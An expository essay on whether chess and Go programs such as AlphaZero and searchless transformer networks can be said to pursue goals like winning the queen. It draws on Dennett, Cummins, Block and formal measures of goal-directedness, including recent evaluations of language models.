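# Implicit and Explicit Goals in Learned Systems: Does a Chess Program Need the Concept of a Queen to Pursue Winning?

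## What the question about the queen asks

People often explain a machine's behavior by naming a goal that nobody can find inside it. Philosophers of mind have long asked whether such an explanation can be true or is only a handy way of talking. The question also matters in practice to researchers who train neural networks and want to know what those networks will pursue.

In a well-known example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the designer of a chess program complained to him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The queen is the strongest piece, and bringing it out early is a beginner's mistake because the opponent can attack it with less valuable pieces and gain time whenever it has to retreat. The complaint helped predict the program's play, since an opponent could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. Yet Dennett pointed out that nothing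 explicitly represented in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Cummins (1986) opened *Inexplicit Information* with this passage and argued that such a program can carry the information without believing it.

A strong chess program reliably goes after the opponent's queen when there is a way to win it, though in the programs of the last decade nobody wrote an instruction to do so. Perhaps the program has the goal of winning the queen as a means to winning the game. Or perhaps it only plays good moves, and an onlooker notices afterwards that many of them won queens. The answer depends largely on how the program picks its moves.

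### How the programs choose a move

The oldest design combines a scoring rule written by people with a search, which tries out sequences of moves and compares where they lead. Shannon (1950) set out this design in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. He proposed rule-of-thumb piece values, which Chess Programming Wiki's *Point Value* lists as 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The program adds up the values of its own pieces and subtracts the total for the opponent's. Cafiero (2026) starts from the same difference in *Chess*, a university course page, then adds refinements such as mobility and the exposure of the king.

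The search runs through the legal moves, the replies to them, and so on to some depth, and scores the final positions. It then works backwards, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. Suppose one line gives up a bishop and takes the queen. The final position scores 9 − 3 = 6 points better than the starting one. If the opponent cannot avoid the line and the program has nothing better, the search returns that line's first move.

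By 2016 the hand-written evaluation had grown elaborate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the leading engine, Stockfish, scored a position as a weighted sum of many features, including pawn structure, trapped pieces and king safety. Top engines have since mostly abandoned this design. Stockfish's developers removed the handcrafted evaluation in version 16.1 and now rely entirely on neural networks. For version 19 they trained on hundreds of billions of positions rescored by a network from another program, Leela Chess Zero. Since version 15.1, a Stockfish evaluation of +1 no longer means one pawn, because the developers tie it to the likelihood of winning instead.

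AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver and colleagues introduced, keeps a search but has no hand-written score at all. Its neural network takes in a position *s* and puts out two things,

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s).$$

Here **p** gives every legal move a probability, *v* estimates the result of the game, and θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The policy network produces **p**, and the value network, or value head, produces *v*. During play, the search uses **p** to choose which moves to examine and *v* to evaluate the resulting positions.

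Training starts from random parameters. The program plays against itself, with 800 simulated continuations for each move, and when a game ends the rules supply a number *z*: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. The training procedure then adjusts θ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2.$$

The squared term grows when the estimate *v* differs from the actual result *z*. The middle term grows when the network's move probabilities differ from **π**, the probabilities produced by the search. The last term only keeps the parameters small. Since **π** comes from the program's own search, *z* is the only outside measure of its play that the network receives. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess without being given any value for a queen. If positions without a queen tend to end in losses, *v* falls for such positions, and the search then steers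 away from them.

In practice, *z* can depend on the program's own value estimate rather than on a finished game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained the system afresh to study it. In 80% of the self-play games, they allowed resignation once the value estimate fell to an expected score of 5% or less.

Two open-source programs, Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess, and KataGo, which plays Go, follow AlphaZero's approach. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board. If the network misjudges one corner, it gets a correction about that corner, whereas AlphaZero's network would learn only that the game was lost. AlphaZero is therefore the better case for studying what a program can learn from winning and losing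 alone.

A network can also choose moves without search. Some players of this kind are AlphaZero's or Leela's network with the search switched off, and others are trained differently. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, with 50 milliseconds per move. They then trained networks to predict those 15.3 billion estimates. Because Stockfish searches, the training labels already contain the results of search. The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the chess site Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 there against other programs.

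A chess program can play "without search" in two ways, and the difference matters for anyone looking for goals. In policy play, the network runs once and the program makes the move with the highest probability. In value play, the program evaluates the outcome of every legal move and chooses the best. Ruoss and colleagues' 270-million-parameter network works by value. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe this as emulating a search of depth 1. That seems right, since a written procedure still compares where the moves lead, which doesn't happen in policy play.

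Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that shows what each step adds. The ratings below are on the Elo scale, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points in eleven games.

| Program | Policy alone | Value alone | With 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search adds several hundred points in both rows. Comparing moves by value matters less as the networks improve. By Monroe and Chalmers's figures, it adds 233 points over policy play for AlphaZero's network but only 38 for their own largest network, which has 243 million parameters. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a related Leela network, BT4, which won all five of its single-pass games against a human rated above 2100. These games show that one pass is enough for strong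 chess, though five games against a player of that strength would not establish grandmaster level (the title requires a rating of 2500).

### Four things "the concept of a queen" may mean

Nobody in the dispute denies that AlphaZero can tell a queen from a rook. But having "the concept of a queen" can mean at least four things: having a label for the piece, knowing how it moves, estimating its worth, or having "win the queen" as a target connected with winning the game.

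AlphaZero's input already labels the queens. The input is a stack of 8×8 layers, with one cell per square. According to McGrath and colleagues, the first twelve layers give the positions of the king, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, with separate layers for each side. One layer therefore has a 1 wherever the opponent has a queen and a 0 everywhere else. Seven earlier positions and information about castling and draws bring the total to 119 layers. The input distinguishes queens from other pieces but doesn't indicate that they matter.

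Monroe and Chalmers found an attention head in the first of their largest model's fifteen layers that always attends to the opponent's queen. (An attention head lets the computation for one square draw on information from others.) A head that early in the network, doing the same thing in every position, shows only that the network uses the queen's label, not that it aims to capture the queen.

AlphaZero also gets some of its information about how the queen moves from its designers, who supplied the rules of chess. The search uses these rules to work out the position that follows a move, and the program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. The network still has to learn something about movement for its estimates to take account of threats, and there is good evidence that such networks do. Monroe and Chalmers report that most attention heads in their models follow the movement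 of a particular piece, linking a square to those a bishop's move or a knight's move away.

A hand-written program stores its estimate of a queen's worth as a number that anyone can look up. AlphaZero has no such entry. Its network could have learned to count pieces, or it could judge whole positions without ever valuing a queen separately. An example from Monroe and Chalmers suggests that learned judgements can differ greatly from a count of pieces. In one position, their largest model gave Black a 40.3% chance of winning because of a move that trapped a white rook. When they removed a white pawn, which puts Black further ahead by any count of material, the trap no longer worked and the estimate fell to 17.1%. They picked this single position to illustrate the model's style, so it is weak evidence of how the model values pieces in general.

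A program could rate queens at nine pawns without representing the capture of a particular queen as a target. Shannon's design works this way. Its table lists the queen's value as 9, but the search only compares totals, and the program captures a queen because that line of play leads to the best total. Conversely, a network might have learned to play the moves that win queens in thousands of kinds of position without containing any estimate of what a queen is worth.

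So the label is settled and the knowledge of movement is close to it. The dispute concerns the worth and the target.

### The same question in Go

In Go, the question applies to arrangements of stones rather than to a kind of piece, because every stone is alike. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a point that borders several stones of the group counts only once, a rule that *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) builds into its input. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the group is captured and comes off the board. An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. A group with two eyes is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A ladder is a chase in which the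 attacker threatens capture with every move. Each escape leaves the defender's stones with only two liberties, and the attacker then fills one, so the chase can run across the board.

AlphaZero's input for Go has 17 layers. Sixteen show the two players' stones in the current position and the seven before it, and one shows whose turn it is. No layer marks groups, liberties, eyes or ladders. The search applies the capture rule, which depends on liberties, but the network receives only the resulting stones. If the network uses anything like the idea of a group, it had to learn that idea, whereas in chess its input already marks the queens.

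Other Go programs receive more hand-designed input features. *CH-Go* (2023) counts 48 in the policy network of the earlier AlphaGo, and argues that liberties are so important tactically that they need explicit encoding. AlphaZero's results count against that as a general claim, because after eight hours of training without any such feature it was already stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The extra features do reduce the training needed, however. KataGo's input marks stones with one, two or three liberties and stones that a ladder would capture. When Wu removed these and the other Go-specific inputs, along with two small adjustments to endgame play, the program reached a rating of 1168, compared with 1329 for the full version after the same amount of self-play computation. He estimated that it would need about 1.55 times as much training to catch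 up.

If an experiment finds information about liberties inside KataGo's network, it may only have found what Wu put in. Finding the same information in a network that received only stones would show that training had produced it.

### Goals and representations

A terminal goal is an outcome that a system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it leads to something else. LessWrong's *terminal vs instrumental* gives the examples of eating chocolate, which people enjoy without thinking of further consequences, and getting into a car, which they mostly do to drive somewhere. An instrumental goal can be recognized by the fact that it lapses when its purpose does. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines someone who has pocketed the car keys and is about to leave home to buy chocolate when the radio reports that an earthquake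 has destroyed the shop's supply. That person immediately loses any reason to carry the keys, get into the car or drive to the shop.

For a chess program, the terminal goal, if it has one, is to win the game. Winning the opponent's queen would be an instrumental goal. Some positions distinguish pursuing the queen as a means to winning from pursuing it for its own sake. In a trap called Légal's mate, White leaves the queen where a black bishop can take it, and if the bishop does, White gives checkmate two moves later. A player who pursues queens as a means to winning declines the capture, while one who pursues them for their own sake takes the queen and loses. Until someone has tested a program for this difference, "intermediate target" is a safer name for a state short of winning that the program tends to bring about, because the term leaves open whether that state is a goal.

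The other distinction is between explicit representations and implicit information. An explicit representation is an internal state that stands for a thing or an outcome and that the system uses as standing for it. The 9 in Shannon's table is explicit because it stands for the worth of a queen and the scoring rule uses it that way. Information is implicit when it shapes what a system does but no internal state stands for it. Dennett's program could have worked this way. Suppose its scoring rule gave a small bonus for every square its pieces could reach. Early in the game, few moves open up as many squares as a queen move, so the program would bring its queen out early in game after game, and the only trace of this tendency in its memory would be the bonus.

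The two distinctions can cross. The AI Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value* says that the idea of a terminal value does not apply usefully to every AI, and a chess example on the AI Alignment Forum wiki shows why. A simple program maximises the value of its pieces three turns ahead, which the wiki calls an instrumental value that serves an *implicit* terminal value of winning. But a program that only counts pieces would take the queen even if that let its opponent checkmate it on the fourth turn. The programmer connected pieces with winning, but the program keeps maximising their value even when this stops helping it win, so it is doubtful that "instrumental" is the right word.

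AlphaZero with its search has an explicit stand-in for winning, the estimate *v*, which the search uses at every step, but its designers did not write in a goal of winning the queen. In single-pass policy play, even *v* is not used to choose the move. The program simply plays the most probable move, and neither winning the queen nor winning the game is an explicit goal in that procedure.

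## The view that behaving as if it had a goal is enough

On one view, a system has a goal when assuming that goal lets people predict its behavior better than they otherwise could. A single-pass network could therefore have the goal of winning the queen, or of winning the game, even if neither goal can be found inside it. Dennett, the view's best-known defender, used chess computers as an example from early on.

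### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett's "Intentional Systems" describes three ways to predict what such a machine will do. From the physical stance, a person uses the circuits and the laws of physics to predict the next move. From the design stance, a person ignores the circuits and relies on how the program works. For example, someone who knows that Shannon's program searches to a certain depth and adds up piece values can do the same calculations and find the same move. From the intentional stance, a person treats the program as a rational player that wants to win and knows the position, and asks what such a player would do.

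*The Intentional Stance*, a textbook page that shares its title with Dennett's 1987 book, points out that people could hardly play well against a chess program while reasoning about semiconductors or code. They think instead that the program is threatening a knight in order to expose the queen, and their game goes the same way whether or not anything in the computer matches that thought.

This case is stronger for trained networks. The design stance works for Shannon's program because he chose its rules. DeepMind's engineers chose AlphaZero's training procedure, but its moves depend on millions of parameters that nobody can read as rules for playing chess. Yet a club player who takes AlphaZero's queen on a defended square can immediately predict that it will recapture.

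The story of the program that brought its queen out early comes from Dennett's "A Cure for the Common Code?" (1977), a review of a book by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor held that beliefs and desires are real internal states, something like sentences in the head, that cause behavior. Dennett thought the designer's remark was true of the rival program and useful to anyone playing against it, although the program contained no sentence that matched it. In *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988), he still saw no argument that the usefulness of such talk showed that Fodor's internal states exist.

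### Patterns that exist whether or not anyone notices them

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argued that a goal can depend on a stance and still be as objective as a pattern in a picture. He printed six frames of 900 dots from one instruction, which was to make ten rows of ninety dots, each starting with ten black dots, then ten white, and so on. The instruction produces five black bars, which he blurred with different amounts of random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the cleanest frame as the instruction plus a list of the dots that break it takes far fewer, but for the noisiest frame that list is so long that the instruction saves nothing. By Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the frame is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

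Observers still differ in which patterns they can pick out. Expert chess players can recall a position from a real game almost perfectly after a glance, but they do much worse with a random arrangement of the same pieces. Novices find both equally hard to recall. The real position contains a pattern even though novices cannot see it.

Dennett estimated that in chess the intentional stance can usually rule out only ninety percent of the legal moves. By his own test, that is still very useful. In a position with 35 legal moves, it takes about 5.1 bits to specify one of them. If assuming that the program is trying to win leaves three or four candidates, it takes only about 1.8 bits. That is 3.3 fewer bits per move, or about 130 fewer over forty moves, as long as the program never plays a move that the stance ruled out. But the predictor must already know a fair amount of chess, because someone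 who can't recognize a bad move can't use the assumption to rule anything out.

The same test applies to "it is trying to win the queen". Someone who could calculate as well as the program would gain nothing from this description, because they could work out the move from the goal of winning alone. A club player can't do that, so the description may help them see what the next five moves are for. By Dennett's standard, then, the queen seems to be a real target, even though a better predictor wouldn't need to mention it.

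On this view, a result that a program regularly brings about counts as a goal only if supposing that the program wants it helps people predict what the program will do. Dennett compared beliefs to centers of gravity, which are abstract but help people predict how objects move. He contrasted these with his "lost sock center", the center of the smallest sphere containing every sock he had ever lost, which is equally well defined but has no use. A chess program moves pieces to dark squares in every game, but supposing that it wants them there does not help anyone predict its play.

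Dennett called his position mild realism. In *Real Patterns*, he distinguishes it from the eliminativism he attributes to Paul Churchland, the view that science will discard beliefs and desires altogether. The textbook page nevertheless classes Dennett with the eliminativists.

### Chess engines in the argument about AI risk

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects smarter-than-human AI to cause human extinction unless governments intervene, uses a similar standard. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) defines an AI's behavior as goal-oriented if the AI persistently changes the world in ways that produce a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it has human-like desires or emotions.

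The example is Stockfish, which will not go easy on an opponent, whatever they do. It changes its plan immediately if the opponent blocks it, and it anticipates obstacles. Stockfish has an internal score tied to the likelihood of winning, which could be considered its internal goal. But MIRI's definition does not use that score, and would apply equally to a network without search that played as persistently.

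MIRI does not discuss the queen, but the definition suggests that the queen matters only while it helps the engine win. An engine that changes its plans so readily will chase a queen on one move and give up the chase on the next, while still pursuing the win. MIRI's researchers argue that solving long problems is essentially the same as behaving this way, so they expect very capable AI to be just as persistent. A forum post titled *Chess bots do not have goals* objected to the comparison, and a MIRI employee replied that the chess examples were "just existence proofs".

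### Thermostats and lookup tables

Critics object that a standard based on prediction is too easy to meet. We can predict what a thermostat does by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees, but few people think a thermostat wants anything.

Dennett accepted the thermostat as the simplest artifact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) explain in *Agents and Devices* why it only barely meets the standard for having a goal. The rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal and predicts the same behavior, so attributing a goal adds nothing. For a strong chess program, no rule that short predicts nearly as much as "it wants to win."

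A lookup table is a harder case for this view. Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet only one might be intelligent, because they produce the behavior differently. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. The machine would talk like an intelligent person, but Block held that all the intelligence it displayed belonged to the people who wrote the conversations.

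A table that listed a best move for every chess position would go after queens whenever doing so was best. By assuming that it wants to win, we could predict its moves as well as we can predict AlphaZero's. If the table has no goals, then a system can be predictable in this way without having a goal.

Block did not require intelligence to come from any particular mechanism. He thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny intelligence to Martians just because their minds worked differently from ours. His argument was about intelligence, not goals, so someone could agree that the table has no thoughts and still insist that it pursues wins.

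Dennett replied that nobody could build such a machine because there are too many possible conversations. The same is true of chess, which has more than 10⁴⁰ positions. Any player that fits in a real computer must exploit regularities in the game, so good play is strong evidence of some internal organization. That seems right about real machines, but it only makes behavior good evidence for a goal, whereas Block was asking whether the right behavior is all there is to having the property. *Behaviorism and psychologism* (Ben-Yami, 2005) argues instead that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

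### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They treat a system either as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which chooses whatever best serves some goal. They start with even odds and update on what the system does:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

*M_g* is the probability of the observed behavior under a weighted mix of possible goals, and *M_d* is its probability under a weighted mix of possible rules.

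One experiment tested this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. Under the agent explanation, the triangle wants to reach one of the balloons and makes occasional mistakes. Under the device explanation, it picks each step based on its last step and whatever is on the square ahead, which allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules. The table gives the negative logarithm of each explanation's probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

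| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The gap of 6.9 for the direct route to the magenta balloon means odds of roughly 940 to 1 in favor of an agent. The detour to the blue balloon still counts as goal-directed, because a simple rule would be unlikely to get there at all.

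The change of balloons is the case most like the queen. The agent's score of 30.3 comes from a version of the calculation that lets the agent switch goals from time to time. If the agent can't switch, its score is 92.1 and the device explains the path better. A chess program that seems to pursue the queen for six moves and then a passed pawn could look like an agent with changing goals. But if "win the game" is also on the list of goals, it may explain the whole sequence without switching.

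Orseau and colleagues discussed AlphaGo's policy network, which plays well without search, but did not run the calculation on it or any other game-playing network. They thought that it strongly invites the intentional stance, even though it only reacts to the current position. A mechanical description would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short.

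Whether the goal is the better description of a chess program depends on how much play the observer has seen. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network has 270 million parameters, which take about 4.3 billion bits to write out at 16 bits each. The parameters predict every move exactly, while "it wants to win" leaves, on Dennett's estimate, about 1.8 bits of uncertainty per move. On this simple count, the goal gives the shorter description until the observer has seen about 2.4 billion moves, or 60 million games, after which the full list of parameters is shorter.

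The comparison also depends on which rival rules are allowed. If they include every possible program, some of those "devices" will work out what an agent would do and then do it, which weakens the contrast between devices and agents. For this reason, Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing descriptions that take more computing time. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that they tested their method only in small gridworlds, and attempts experiments in more complex environments.

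### Asking what would have happened otherwise

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm fits this definition if it would change its prices when its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but it doesn't fit the definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper uses the rock as an example against Orseau and colleagues, whose method considers only what a system actually does and so might count the rock as an agent.

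Their small example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The ice is slippery, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. Now the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only one time in ten, and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. The two chances swap. A mouse that wants the cheese will start going left, while a mouse that merely turns right will carry on as before. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses such experiments to work out which variables are decisions and which outcomes they serve.

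In chess, the experiment would be to change the rules so that capturing the opponent's queen loses the game at once. Training AlphaZero again under this rule would produce a network that leaves queens alone, but a network already trained under the old rules would go on capturing them. Kenton and colleagues draw this distinction for reinforcement learning in general. They count the training process as an agent, but usually not the learned policy, because it no longer changes. They treat a thermostat the same way. It will not adapt if somebody turns the heater into a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known.

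A frozen network still responds to differences between positions. It may take a queen in one game and decline it in Légal's mate. But its policy, in the sense of its whole list of responses to positions, stays fixed. Restoring AlphaZero's search changes this, at least in part. If its programmers gave the search the new rule, it would find that capturing the queen loses and avoid the capture without retraining.

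Under this definition, Block's table is clearly not an agent by itself, although the table together with the people who filled it in would be one. The drawback is that a finished chess network is not an agent by itself either. Kenton and colleagues accept that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, leave that process out. They ask whether a machine's internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs about a partly hidden world, and this test could be applied to the finished network alone.

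### Scoring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to Dennett's idea and give it a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They write the candidate goal as a utility function *U*, which assigns a value to each outcome. For every level of success at *U*, they take the policy that reaches that level while being otherwise as random as possible. The measure is how much better the best of these model policies predicts the system's choices than blind guessing does:

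$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D \mid \mathbf{Pa}_D) - \log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

Here π is the system's actual policy, *D* is a decision, **Pa**_D is the information available for it, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options.

In their worked case, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it with probability 0.8. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A model policy with rationality β goes toward the cheese with probability

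$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}},$$

which equals 0.8 when β = log 2. The average log-probability that this model gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing between two options gives log ½ = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores the maximum, 0.69. So does a mouse that always avoids it, because the measure records how well the cheese predicts the behavior, whichever way the mouse goes.

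The measure applies directly to a frozen chess network. Suppose a position has 35 legal moves, one of which wins, while another captures the queen but loses. The network plays the winning move with probability 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over the other moves. If the winning move has a utility of 1 and the others 0, MEG is 2.88 out of a possible 3.56. If only capturing the queen has a utility of 1, MEG is 0.02. The two goals would get the same score if capturing the queen were the only winning move. A test therefore needs positions where different moves achieve the two goals, and ordinary games may contain few of them.

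MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's decisions can affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, the system is at least as goal-directed toward that state as toward the outcome. Its behavior favors the same intermediate state in all circumstances, so it can't be distinguished from the pursuit of a terminal goal. Capturing a queen doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because a program can win without doing so. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a program that plays to win will also score highly on goal-directedness toward capturing queens.

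In a further experiment, they measured optimal policies on a grid where the agent had to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. As they widened the region from one square to four, the score for the true goal fell, because success became easier and so was weaker evidence that the policy was aiming for it. When they had an algorithm search for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed high. The policies always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares predicted their behavior better than the true goal did. Similarly, if a chess program usually beat weak opponents by winning their queens first, "win the queen" might fit its games better than "win the game", even though training had rewarded only the result.

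MEG is difficult to scale up. Computing it for winning at chess requires knowing how good each move really is, and nobody knows this for most positions. MacDermott and colleagues ran only small gridworld experiments. The result also depends on which outcomes the researcher thinks to include. They suggest that studying a network's internal algorithms could eventually identify the outcomes it pursues, in a way that remains valid when conditions change.

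### Applications to language models

Choosing which outcomes to use when measuring goal-directedness is especially awkward for a language model. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead measures how far a model uses the abilities it has. The tasks require a model to combine several abilities, and the measure accounts for how good the model is at each. A model that can do each part but does not combine them to reach the goal gets a low score. Across four main tasks, most of the models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed. All of them predate the current generation, so the results are weak evidence about today's systems, but distinguishing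 ability from willingness is useful for chess too. A network that misses a way to win the queen may not have winning it as a target, or may be unable to find the move.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem. The experimenters first tested what their agent could do, then altered its environment and gave it tasks with several goals. Its behavior held up when they transformed a task without making it harder, and when the task required instrumental goals. But it did worse on harder tasks, and irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected it. Because a failure could reflect a lack of ability rather than the absence of a goal, the experimenters also trained probes, small models that extract information from a network's internal activity, to test whether the goal was represented there before and after the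 agent reasoned.

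## The view that a goal must be represented inside the program

Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that a system has a goal only if an internal state represents the outcome and helps produce the behavior. On this view, a chess program that lacks such a state could win queens in game after game without having the goal of winning them. Training a probe to find a goal makes sense only if a goal can be an internal state of this kind.

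Cummins agreed with Dennett that it is useful to say a program "thinks it should get its queen out early". But he doubted that people should talk this way without asking how the description relates to what the program explicitly represents. To examine that relation, he imagined a program called CHESS and considered several ways it could come to bring its queen out early.

### Four ways to bring the queen out early

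In one possible case, CHESS has the goal of bringing out the queen, although nothing in the program's text mentions it. In certain circumstances, one of its rules makes it set the goal of deploying whichever piece it currently rates highest. Those circumstances usually arise early in the game, when the highest-rated piece is the queen, so the running program regularly constructs the goal "deploy the queen". Cummins called this case boring and assumed that Dennett meant something else. The case is more interesting for a trained network, because its engineers can read all of its code without knowing what states its activity will contain during a game. They therefore can't conclude from the code that the network never constructs such a goal.

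In the other cases, CHESS never constructs a state that means "deploy the queen", but information to that effect still helps explain how it plays. Cummins called this inexplicit information. He accepted that it could be false, as it is here, since bringing the queen out early is bad advice.

The information may lie in the order in which the program does things. Cummins described a program that diagnoses faulty circuits and checks the capacitors only after confirming that the power supply works. When it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is fine, although it hasn't stored this anywhere. Suppose that CHESS considers moves with its least valuable pieces first, and goes on to a more valuable piece only if it has found nothing acceptable. The programmer might expect this to keep the queen back early in the game. But CHESS also rates aggressive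 moves highly, because the programmer was thinking of later parts of the game. Few opening moves are aggressive, so CHESS rejects the moves of its less valuable pieces and gets to the queen much too soon, having in effect decided that only a queen move will do.

The information may also lie in the program's surroundings. Directions such as "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon" can lead a visitor to Cummins's house without stating where it is. Nobody could work out the location from the directions alone, and if the car is parked elsewhere, the same directions may lead to the bus depot. A chess program's surroundings include its opponent's play. CHESS might use poor tactics for controlling the center, which good opponents tend to exploit in similar ways until only the queen can protect its knights, so the queen comes out early in most games. Cummins thought that Dennett's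 description would be misleading here, because neither CHESS nor its programmer thinks anything about deploying the queen, and the opponent, if anyone, has that goal.

Finally, CHESS may contain the rule "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" and carry it out. While it runs, it represents the positions of the pieces and the fact that the game has just begun, but not the rule.

An experimenter could tell these cases apart by changing one thing at a time. If the habit comes from the order in which CHESS considers its pieces, changing the order should stop it. If it comes from the opponents, CHESS should keep its queen on its starting square against beginners who never threaten its knights. If it comes from a rule, deleting the rule should stop it. Opponents could also account for some of the queens that a strong program captures. A player sometimes has to give up the queen to avoid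 checkmate, and those captures are poor evidence that the program was trying to capture the queen.

### Executing a rule and believing it

CHESS's rule looks the most like a belief because its wording is almost exactly what Dennett's designer attributed to the rival program. Cummins still denied that CHESS believes it. A rubber band stretches when pulled, and one could write this as a rule that the band executes, but nobody thinks the band knows the rule. Executing the queen rule likewise gives CHESS only a disposition to bring its queen out, while it was the programmer who believed that the queen should come out early.

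For Cummins, a belief requires a representation that exists in the system, can serve as a premise in reasoning and can be assessed against evidence. He offered these as the main necessary conditions and did not claim that they were sufficient. CHESS's representation of the board can meet them if CHESS can learn, but the queen rule fails because the program cannot draw conclusions from it or discover that it is bad advice.

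One might object that an ordinary computer stores the whole program, so its memory contains the rule. Cummins replied that a different system, the interpreter software that runs the program, reads this copy, and CHESS never uses it. If engineers built CHESS directly into a circuit, it would play the same moves, and the machine would contain no copy of the rule.

These conditions give different results for AlphaZero with and without its search. The search may start with a high estimate for capturing a queen and lower it after examining the replies, so the estimate serves as something like a premise that later evidence can correct. Without the search, nothing can correct the network's judgement of the capture before the program makes the move.

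Cummins discussed belief rather than goals, but one of his examples shows what an instrumental goal would require. When an appliance won't start, most people combine the goal of starting it with the belief that an unplugged appliance won't start, and derive the subgoal of finding out whether it is plugged in. An expert repairer just follows the rule "if it doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in". Cummins expected a system that reasons from the belief to be slower than one that uses the rule, and to make different mistakes.

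A subgoal derived from a larger goal is dropped when it no longer serves that goal. A person who learns that the whole street has lost power won't bother checking the plug, while a system that only executes the rule will check it anyway. Similarly, one chess program might derive the subgoal of taking a particular queen from the goal of winning and the belief that an extra queen usually wins, while another might just follow a rule to take queens. The two programs could make the same moves in nearly every game, but on Cummins's account they would still differ in what they know.

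In *On Being Inexplicit*, Chandler (2000) thought that Cummins had picked the wrong mental state, and that the designer's remark makes more sense as a report that the program wants its queen out early. Chandler proposed that a system can desire something tacitly, with no internal state that stands for it, if the system's behavior has the function of bringing it about. For example, certain fungi strangle roundworms that rub against them. The fungus has a state that detects the rubbing but none that stands for a meal, yet people naturally say that it kills the worm because it wants to eat it.

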